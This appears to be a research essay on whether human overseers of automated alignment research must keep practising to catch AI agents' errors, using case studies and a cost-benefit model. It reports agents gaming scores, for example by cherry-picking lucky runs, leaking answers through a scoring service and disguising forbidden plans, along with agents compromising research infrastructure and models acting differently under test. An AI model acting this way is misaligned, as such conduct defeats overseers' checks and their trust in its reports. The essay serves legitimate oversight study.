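Formal proofs fit the compiler analogy best, because other people can write independent proof checkers to confirm the first checker's result. Overseers could probably stop checking such proofs by hand without harm, as long as someone still understands what each theorem means. The analogy fits proofs in ordinary prose less well, since research mathematicians split almost evenly on whether some of the short proofs Inglis and Alcock showed them were valid.

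Engineers often compare coding agents to compilers. The comparison is reasonable for a function that computes a standard statistic, because a few tests with known answers will show whether it works. It is much less reasonable for a whole experiment. A compiler's input already specifies what the program should do, and the compiler's choices don't change the result. An agent that runs an experiment also makes the fuzzy choices that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, and a different definition of a lie, for example, could turn a worrying result into a reassuring one.

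Errors in such choices may go unnoticed. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the code still runs without errors and the score goes up. By contrast, the people who tested a ruined batch of Fogbank could see that it was bad. Overseers who stop running experiments are therefore most at risk when a mistake produces a believable number rather than an obvious failure.

Independent checks can make up for some of this. A laboratory can have agents based on another company's model repeat an analysis, much as compiler developers compare rival compilers. When compilers disagree, the written language standard determines which is wrong, but two competent experiments can differ for many legitimate reasons, so someone has to decide whether the disagreement matters. The models may also miss the same problems, including ones that a person running the experiment by hand would notice.

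Alignment research has plenty of specialists now, but like the operators of Bainbridge's early automated plants, they learned by doing the work themselves, and their successors may not. When the Navy revived celestial navigation, it could draw on an academy that had never stopped teaching it. If every alignment laboratory hands its experiments to agents at about the same time, no institution may still be teaching the skills when they are needed again.

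Coding should be the quickest skill to relearn, judging by how soon the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial could use an unfamiliar library. Nobody knows how long it takes to regain a sense of when an experimental result is too good to be true. The NNSA allowed two years to relearn how to make one material, which is far longer than AI companies usually leave between models. Relearning also can't begin until someone notices that the skill is lost. The NNSA knew in 2000 that it had lost its Fogbank experts, but an overseer whose judgement has worsened may feel as confident as ever.

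Deciding whether a model is safe is much more like certifying a warhead than doing arithmetic. In both cases, experts use partial tests and simulations to judge an event they can't safely stage. But a warhead design stays fixed for decades, while AI models change every few months and some behave differently when they detect a test. It is therefore harder for overseers to rely on old experience, or to stay ready by running a routine experiment every quarter. The American programme has designers practise every stage of the work, including certification. A laboratory that copied it would have overseers build a complete safety case for a model in which colleagues had hidden a known danger, and would then tell the overseers whether they had missed it.

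## Case reports: overseeing work that AI now does

In most of the historical cases, a tool took over one part of a job. AI now does much of the work in alignment research and software, and some of it in medicine and mathematics. Some people who check that work have described or measured what happened. None of these reports comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people to keep practising or to stop, so they can't settle whether checkers need practice. They do show what people had to know to catch particular errors.

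### Nine agents and two researchers

The closest case is Anthropic's project from April 2026, in which Claude agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small public models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak one stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one, about eight times larger, for an AI system that knows more than they do. In the main task, the strong model sees two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The researcher, human or AI, has to train it to do this well without using the correct answers.

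The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (strong model's accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75% then scores 0.75.

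Two of the researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four published methods for seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked far more hours than the two people but cost only $22 an hour.

People also gave the agents some direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, explains that each agent was given a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as a suggestion to try reweighting the data. Agents without one soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The most useful direction was therefore a vague hint for each agent, which someone who reads the field's papers could probably write without running experiments.

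Checking the results took more knowledge, because the agents kept finding ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some of their tricks worked only on two extra tasks, which involved judging solutions to maths and coding problems.

| What agents did | What a person needs to know to catch it |
|---|---|
| Had the strong model pick the most common answer to each maths problem, which was usually right | A method should rely on the weak model's teaching or on what the strong model already knows |
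| Ran the coding solutions against tests to see which ones worked | The same |
| Grouped coding solutions by the AI model that wrote them, and worked out which groups were usually right | Style can reveal which model wrote a solution, and some models write better code |
| Trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it | How much scores vary by chance, and that picking the best of many runs inflates them |
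| Changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose | A scoring service can leak the correct answers to anyone who submits often enough |

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Detecting them doesn't require the skill to invent a better training method. Someone who understood the purpose of the task and read the agents' code could have seen that an agent was running tests. Catching the lucky runs requires the habit of measuring random variation, which the strongest human researchers in TasteVal had.

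A routine check would have missed some of the tricks. Researchers often test a method on data unlike the data it learned from, expecting a shortcut to stop working there. On the maths and coding tasks, the shortcuts kept working, so someone had to ask where each method was getting its information.

Hands-on experience may have helped the researchers recognise the cheating, but it evidently didn't let them foresee it. None of them predicted any of the tricks before running the agents, although two of them worked on the same problem by hand for a week. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found another. The people who caught the tricks were all active researchers, so we don't know whether former researchers would have caught them too.

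Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to propose them. This supports the view of Leike, who took part in the project, that checking takes less effort than producing. But it has the same problem as their other finding, because the checkers were themselves in practice at research. They could also still understand all the methods, even one they called alien. That method chose training examples by how well the weak model's labels fitted the way the strong model groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues expect methods to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results.

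### What the 0.97 was worth

The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to the maths and coding tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, while the full study calls it one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the 0.97 method had failed on a production model, but the full study doesn't describe such a test.

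An overseer can catch this discrepancy by reading closely, but interpreting the failure takes more experience. The researchers suspect that they elicited the production model's own preferences too crudely, by making it answer with a single letter, and that a better technique might have worked. An overseer would have to judge whether this explanation is likely or just wishful thinking before approving another attempt.

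### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

In a 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner left much more of the checking to AI. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small models, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods, and several benchmarks measured the improvement. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

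Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's work in technical AI safety, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

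The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. Anthropic's summary reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. It also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

Another comparison gives better evidence about the value of human research taste. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This fits the earlier evidence that experts often can't tell which untested ideas will work, and suggests that laboratories lose little by letting agents choose the ideas when a problem has a clear score.

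The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. AI monitors therefore read each method's code before training and compared it with the rules and with the agent's description. After each run, another monitor read the record of the agents' work, including their reasoning. It found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 is among the methods that the study reports as its best.

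In the first project, the agents surprised the researchers by cherry-picking lucky runs. The follow-up drew on that experience by putting cherry-picking on the monitor's list of offences, so no human had to remember to look for it. The monitor can still miss kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of, and it was a Claude model reading the work of other Claude models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

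The researchers kept some hands-on work. Before they accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from models. This took little time compared with running experiments. It may be one of the best manual tasks to keep, because the agents' work is worth little if the benchmark doesn't measure the fault.

The study also shows why an overseer needs some statistics. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents fixed the faults without degrading the models' capabilities. But the test behind this claim would usually reject a method only if a capability score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the test only rules out a collapse. A good statistician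 could spot the test's weakness without having trained a model.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose between its attempts, so the result may overstate how well its training would work elsewhere. Someone would still have to decide whether the audit is good enough evidence that the model is safe.

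### What Anthropic's staff say

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well means supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One employee was much more worried about this than about losing the ability to do the work alone.

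Several employees described where their judgement came from. A senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned to recognise by writing software "the hard way". A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Another employee missed learning things by accident. People who track down a bug by hand read a lot of irrelevant code, but they learn how the whole system works.

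Staff disagreed about what to do. Some practised without AI. One of them occasionally solved a problem alone to stay sharp, even when Claude could easily have done it. Another employee admitted their skills were fading but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". One engineer rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes coding will someday go back to the way it was.

That engineer may be right about coding but still need the skill, because people who no longer write code may have to judge it every day. The employee who expects lost skills to return also assumes they will notice when they need those skills. Practising without AI addresses both problems, but Anthropic didn't measure whether this practice made anyone better at supervising AI.

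The survey is weak evidence in other ways too. About half of the respondents answered a general invitation, and the rest were the 31% of people messaged directly who replied, so people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The answers weren't anonymous, and employees may not have wanted to criticise their company's product. Most importantly, the survey collected opinions and didn't test anyone's skills. The best models at the time were also much weaker than today's.

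Two later public remarks suggest that some researchers now read much less of what AI produces, but can't show how common this is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher wrote that people had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read the first copy's output.

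### Doctors who get used to AI

Colonoscopy gives a better measure of fading skills, because doctors repeat the same task many times and researchers can count what the doctors find. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for growths that may become cancer, and an AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A drop this large would be unlikely to arise by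 chance.

However, AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier.

A later study found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

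| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI, but the study could have missed a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using AI.

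The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may last only until doctors stop using AI. This would not reassure a laboratory that plans to have its overseers keep using agents. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though doctors may meanwhile have improved for other reasons.

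These studies measure how well doctors work without AI, not how well they judge its suggestions. But to notice a growth that the AI hasn't marked, a doctor has to find it unaided, so doctors who have become worse at working without AI will probably catch fewer of its misses. Doctors who use AI still get plenty of practice at deciding whether a marked spot is really a growth. Overseers may similarly get plenty of practice at judging the problems that agents report, but little at finding problems that agents don't report.

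### Twice as much code, less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the work of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. After ten months, the typical number of proposed code changes per developer had roughly doubled, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones had not risen.

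Meanwhile, people reviewed a much smaller share of the code:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of code changes grew 3.1-fold, so the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

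He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop as human review shrank. This seems to support people who think human review matters less than it used to, but the share of changes that developers reverse is an incomplete measure of quality. Developers reverse a change when they notice a fault, so the measure leaves out undiscovered faults and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Rapid growth can also hide a problem. If a fault takes two months to discover, developers reverse the change in a month with many more new changes, which makes the share of reversals look smaller.

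Ten months is also a short time for a loss of skill to show. Most of these developers presumably learned to program before AI wrote much of their code, just as Bainbridge's first operators had run their plants by hand before automation.

AI also seems to have brought some managers back to hands-on work. Managers increased their output by about 86% after adopting AI, the largest gain of any group. Overseers could use agents to run small projects of their own, which would keep them closer to the research. These projects would not count as the unaided work that a practice regime requires.

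Software companies also have better feedback than alignment researchers do, since customers complain if a feature stops working.

Even the reviews humans still do may not be very independent of AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand code changes or guide their reviews. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in human attention in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose while people wrote fewer review comments per line of code.

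Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits." An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI, as a student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, development that depended on the work would stop until they could. Auditors would check only a sample to keep the cost down.

Such an audit tests whether people understand the work, not whether they could have produced it. Overseers might pass by questioning their agents closely, as the two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did. A laboratory could therefore use audits to identify which overseers need more hands-on practice, instead of requiring it of everyone. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI companies that includes an audit rule of this kind, so there are no results yet.

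Their standard might also need to change for alignment. They would require a deep understanding of how the work was designed and carried out, but only good familiarity with its findings and analysis. In alignment research, the analysis may need the most careful judgment.

### Checking mathematical work

Mathematics has some of the clearest standards of correctness. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described using GPT-5 to help with a proof (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model made a mistake, Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and after several rounds the model came up with something useful. He thought it could help people get unstuck "if you otherwise know what you're doing". At that stage, the expert had to recognise wrong answers and explain the errors.

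If an AI system supplied the main idea for a new algorithm, people might still have to verify and simplify it. Confirming that the algorithm always gives the right answer and runs as fast as claimed takes a thorough education in algorithms, but not the ability to discover the new one. Simplifying it takes more, because it means finding a shorter argument and making sure it works. People who simplify an AI system's result are producing research, so their success wouldn't show that people who only judge research could do the same.

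Overseers could also practice by taking an important result from an agent and trying to reach it in a simpler way. Unlike a routine exercise, this would keep them familiar with the methods agents currently use, and it might expose an error in work the laboratory relies on.

Formal proofs take less human skill to check, because a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step. But if a definition in the formal statement left out a condition, Lean could correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Catching this takes a good understanding of the definitions, which a former researcher could well have. The score in Anthropic's first project had a similar weakness. It measured accuracy correctly, but agents could raise the score in ways that defeated the purpose of the task.

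A grader can check an AI system's physics calculation against a human solution, but the human solution may be the wrong one. A grader who could only compare the two answers would then reject correct work. A physicist can settle the disagreement by following both calculations to the point where they differ and working out which is right. This is quicker than redoing the whole calculation, but it still requires the ability to do the disputed step.

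Physicists can settle such disagreements because a well-defined calculation has one correct answer. Alignment researchers can settle disagreements about a calculation or a bug in the same way, but not disagreements about whether a model's behaviour in a test shows how it will behave after release.

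## Calculation: how much slower research is worth accepting

A laboratory has to decide whether its overseers should practise, even though nobody has yet measured how much practice helps. It can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the time practice takes. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

### Days lost and days saved

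Suppose a project takes T days when overseers do no practice, and that their time limits the pace for a share h of those days. For the rest, the project is waiting for something else, such as a training run that takes three weeks whether or not an overseer is free. If overseers spend a share f of their time on practice, they have 1 − f left for the project, and their part takes 1/(1 − f) times as long. The project then finishes late by

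delay = T × h × f/(1 − f)

If the overseers of a 365-day project practise for half a day a week, f is 10%. The delay is 41 days if their time limits the whole project (h = 1) and 20 days if it limits half of it (h = 0.5). The American rule for nuclear reactor operators, which requires seven eight-hour shifts a quarter, would cause about the same delay because those shifts take up 11% of working hours.

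Practice saves time when an overseer catches an error that they would otherwise have missed. It pays when

serious errors reaching review per year × gain in the chance of catching each × days lost per miss > delay

Suppose two serious errors a year reach human review. Each one missed wastes 400 days, because a team builds a year of work on a false result and then must redo it. Each percentage point added to the chance of catching an error saves 2 × 0.01 × 400 = 8 days a year on average. To make up for 41 days, practice must add 5.1 points, for example by raising the catch rate from 30% to just over 35%.

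| | Share of time (f) | Delay if h = 1 | Gain needed | Delay if h = 0.5 | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, two days a quarter | 3.1% | 12 days | 1.4 points | 6 days | 0.7 points |
| Five of 50 overseers, half-time | 5% | 19 days | 2.4 points | 10 days | 1.2 points |
| Everyone, half a day a week | 10% | 41 days | 5.1 points | 20 days | 2.5 points |
| Everyone, one day a week | 20% | 91 days | 11.4 points | 46 days | 5.7 points |

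The evidence from other fields doesn't settle whether the gains from practice would exceed these thresholds. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points after AI was introduced. If overseers lost as much, and half a day of practice a week prevented it, the gain would just make up for the slower research. If overseers were more like the Norwegian doctors, whose results didn't clearly change, the gain might be too small.

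A gain of five percentage points is also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 30% from one of 35%, a trial would need each group to make about 1,400 independent attempts to catch a planted error. A laboratory could therefore lose 41 days a year to useless practice, or skip practice that would have been worth the time, and not be able to tell from its own results.

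Laboratories could still narrow down some of the inputs. Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues for doing this. One is to look back at known defects and record how much review each had received and how long it took to discover. The other is to direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the laboratory's usual oversight catches the sabotage.

The delay caused by a missed error matters as much as the catch rate. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If a typical miss caused a two-week delay, catching both errors every time would save only 28 days a year, less than the 41 days spent on practice. At the other extreme, the trouble with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

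### Is human time the bottleneck?

Anthropic explains its shortage of code reviewers with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Its engineers merge about eight times as much code as in 2024, but in August 2026 the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If coding had become eight times faster and research less than twice as fast, coding would have taken up at most 57% of the time before, and everything else would take up at least 86% now. With a more cautious fourfold speed-up in coding, everything else would still take up at least 67%.

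"Everything else" includes both human judgement and waiting for computing power, so these figures don't give a value for h. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the important bottlenecks, but it also names computing power as a limit that may matter more as others shrink. If AI systems could build their successors alone, Anthropic expects computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods to set the pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that, in the meantime, people may spend more of their time verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. This could increase h.

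Human review doesn't have to hold up research. Carlsmith describes letting automated research continue while people evaluate the results and intervene only when they find a problem. This would bring h close to zero. But an overseer may find an error after agents have spent a week building on it, so research loses some time even when review catches the error.

If h were 0.1, half a day of practice a week would delay a one-year project by only four days, because overseers could practise while waiting for experiments to finish. To be worth that delay, the practice would need to raise the catch rate by half a percentage point. People who think computing power is the scarcest resource in alignment research therefore have much less reason to object to practice than people who think human attention is.

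The calculation may also overstate the loss, because agents can do other work while they wait for an overseer. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra, its most capable model at the time. The computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. This keeps chips busy but doesn't necessarily help alignment, because while alignment agents wait for a reviewer, a laboratory may give their chips to a team making models more capable.

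Laboratories may not accept a delay. If the deadline stays fixed, practice takes time away from review. In the worst case, 10% less review time means reviewers catch 10% fewer errors, so a catch rate of 30% falls to 27%. Practice would have to make each hour of review 11% more effective to get back to 30%.

There is some evidence that people review less closely as their workloads grow. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, about 80% of code changes without detected AI use still received a human review in mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for those changes, and to 36% for changes made with AI. Reviewers this busy may benefit more from extra time to read code than from practice at writing it.

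### When a miss could be catastrophic

The calculation does not work if a missed error could lead to a catastrophe, because no number of saved research days would make up for one. We can count lives instead, but delay may also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

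If those cures would prevent every death and practice delayed them by 41 days, about 7 million people would die in the meantime, or roughly 0.08% of everyone alive. Practice would still save lives overall if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.08 percentage points.

If there are two errors a year and practice raises the chance of catching each one by five percentage points, an overseer would catch one extra error every ten years on average. A delay of 41 days a year would then be justified only if at least about one missed error in 120 led to such a disaster. The real threshold is probably lower, because even superintelligence would not prevent every death at once, and delaying alignment research by a day may not delay superintelligence by a full day.

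Someone who shares Bostrom's assumptions will accept a lot of risk to avoid a long delay. In the simplest version of Bostrom's argument, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

But Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Counting them would make extinction far worse and justify much longer delays. People alive today also care about more than how long they live, and many would not risk their children's lives or humanity's future for a chance to live much longer.

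Even on these assumptions, waiting can be worthwhile if it makes superintelligence safer. Once AI is capable enough to launch, the best pause in many of Bostrom's scenarios lasts months or a few years. Waiting longer gains little if safety research has already removed most of the risk or is making almost no progress. A 41-day delay is short by comparison, but it is worthwhile only if it makes the launch safer.

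Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. An hour of an overseer's time would be most valuable then, so overseers who need practice should get it beforehand, when it displaces less valuable work.

### If rivals keep going

A laboratory that slows down on its own may lose its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic thinks that more time to deal with AI would probably be good for the world, but that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. It expects it would slow down if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it.

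How much a lead matters depends on what the laboratory plans to do with it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a laboratory that hands the management of AI risk to its AI systems. It guesses that well-prepared systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if the laboratory had a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as one month. A laboratory six weeks ahead that lost 41 days to practice would have a lead of only one day. If its rivals adopted the same practice rule, it could keep its lead.

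Other people want AI development to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). For someone who agrees, a 41-day delay is a benefit, but only if it also slows work on more capable models.

Requiring alignment overseers to practice might slow only safety work. Carlsmith warns of disaster if AI rapidly speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. Unless a laboratory holds back its next model until the alignment research is finished, required practice could put safety work further behind. Applying the requirement to everyone who approves research, including capabilities research, would avoid some of this problem.

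### Skill that fades slowly

The break-even figures are based on the assumption that the gain from practice is immediate. But an experienced researcher who stops practicing today will probably judge research nearly as well next month. Practice slows research from the first week, while its benefit, the skill the researcher would otherwise have lost, grows over time.

Suppose the catch rate of overseers who stop practising falls by three points a year, and half a day of practice a week prevents the loss. The average difference between overseers who practise and those who stop is then 1.5 points in the first year, 4.5 in the second and 7.5 in the third. At eight days per point, practice saves 12 days in the first year, 36 in the second and 60 in the third, but takes 41 days every year. The total time saved equals the total time spent practising after about three years and five months.

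That is a long time in AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a laboratory began this kind of practice in December 2026, it would have made up for only about 37% of the slowdown by then. The figures would be better for new overseers, who have little experience and might gain skill quickly from their first few experiments.

Some practice also produces useful research, which reduces the delay. If half of an overseer's practice time went on work that the project needed anyway, a regime with f = 10% would delay research by 19 days instead of 41, the same as one with f = 5%. Exercises on old problems would not count as needed work, but repeating by hand an experiment that the laboratory is about to rely on might, because it doubles as a careful review. Trying to compete with agents at finding new methods probably wouldn't, given how far agents outscored people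 on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem.

### When people stop judging the work

Practice loses most of its value for oversight once people no longer judge the research. Carlsmith calls this point "hand-off", when people play no meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of automated alignment research. It can happen without an announcement. For example, if agents complete thousands of tasks a day and an overseer approves the results without being able to understand them, the laboratory is already relying on the agents' judgement.

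Keeping people in charge isn't always safer, because people make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired of false alarms. If AI systems were better than the overseers at every relevant part of the job, and at least as trustworthy, replacing the overseers would reduce risk. Capability is probably easier to establish than trustworthiness. People can compare the systems' work with their own over several months, but a system that behaves well during those months might behave differently once nobody can correct it.

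Redwood Research favours handing over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, partly because more capable ones may be harder to align and more likely to scheme. It expects that human work could quickly become uncompetitive after the handover, but that people will need at least a few months beforehand to understand and verify what the systems have done. Those months would shrink little if the AI worked 500 times faster than a person rather than 20. This suggests that h could be high just before the handover, even if computing power limits research the rest of the time.

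The decision to hand over may also be the most important one overseers ever make, because a mistake could be irreversible. It depends on whether the systems are secretly pursuing their own goals, and whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to work people can't check. Practised judgement might help most on fuzzy questions like these. A laboratory that expects to hand over in two years could therefore have a good reason to practise, even though catching ordinary errors would never justify slower research. It should choose exercises that resemble the decision, such as building a safety case.

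Practice could also make people too reluctant to hand research over to the agents. Redwood Research worries that laboratories will delay the handover because it sounds frightening, while they keep building more capable systems. Overseers who feel competent after running small experiments might overestimate how much of the agents' research they still understand.

It is unclear how soon people will have nothing to add. At moments when researchers had gone wrong, Anthropic's best model chose a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher's step had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The first set favours the models and the second favours the researchers, so a fair figure probably lies in between.

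### No practice, a reserve or practice for everyone

The case against practising at all depends on human time being scarce and the gain from practice being small. If h = 1 and practice adds one point to the catch rate, half a day of practice a week loses 41 days of research a year and saves eight. Among the BMJ's reviewers, active investigators did not write better reviews, which gives some support for assuming a small gain. Overseers could spend the time reading more of the agents' work instead, and if people will stop judging research within two years, the skills they already have may last long enough. This argument is much weaker if computing power is the real limit, because practice then slows research very little, or if a single miss could be catastrophic.

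A smaller gain would justify a small reserve of practising overseers. If five of 50 overseers practise half-time, f is 5%, the delay is 19 days and the break-even gain is 2.4 points. Each of the five would practise five times as much as under a rule of half a day a week for everyone, so each might gain more skill. They could also maintain a human research community for the others to learn from.

The reserve's 2.4-point figure holds only if its five members weigh in on every important decision. They have only half their time for review, about 5% of the laboratory's total time, so they can't read everything. If they see only half of the serious errors, they must add 4.8 points to the chance of catching each one they see. Important decisions may also have to wait for these five people, which could make the delay much longer than 19 days.

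A laboratory could use the comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues to decide where to use the reserve. If 25% of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. If each audit is a 90-minute meeting of three people, 17 audits per quarter would take about 0.3% of the working time of 50 overseers, excluding preparation.

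Practice for everyone takes about 21 more days than a reserve, so to be the better choice it must add at least 2.7 points more to the average catch rate. Suppose practice raises each overseer's catch rate by the same amount under either arrangement. Practice for everyone is then better if that gain is above about 5.3 points when the reserve sees half of the serious errors, or above about 13 points when the reserve sees 80% of them.

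The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a laboratory can tell in advance which work needs its best judges. A release decision clearly does, but a flaw in a routine experiment may matter only because a later safety case relies on it. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, none of the researchers predicted the tricks the agents would use. If serious errors are usually that hard to foresee, whoever reads the work first needs the skill to notice them, and that could be any of the 50.
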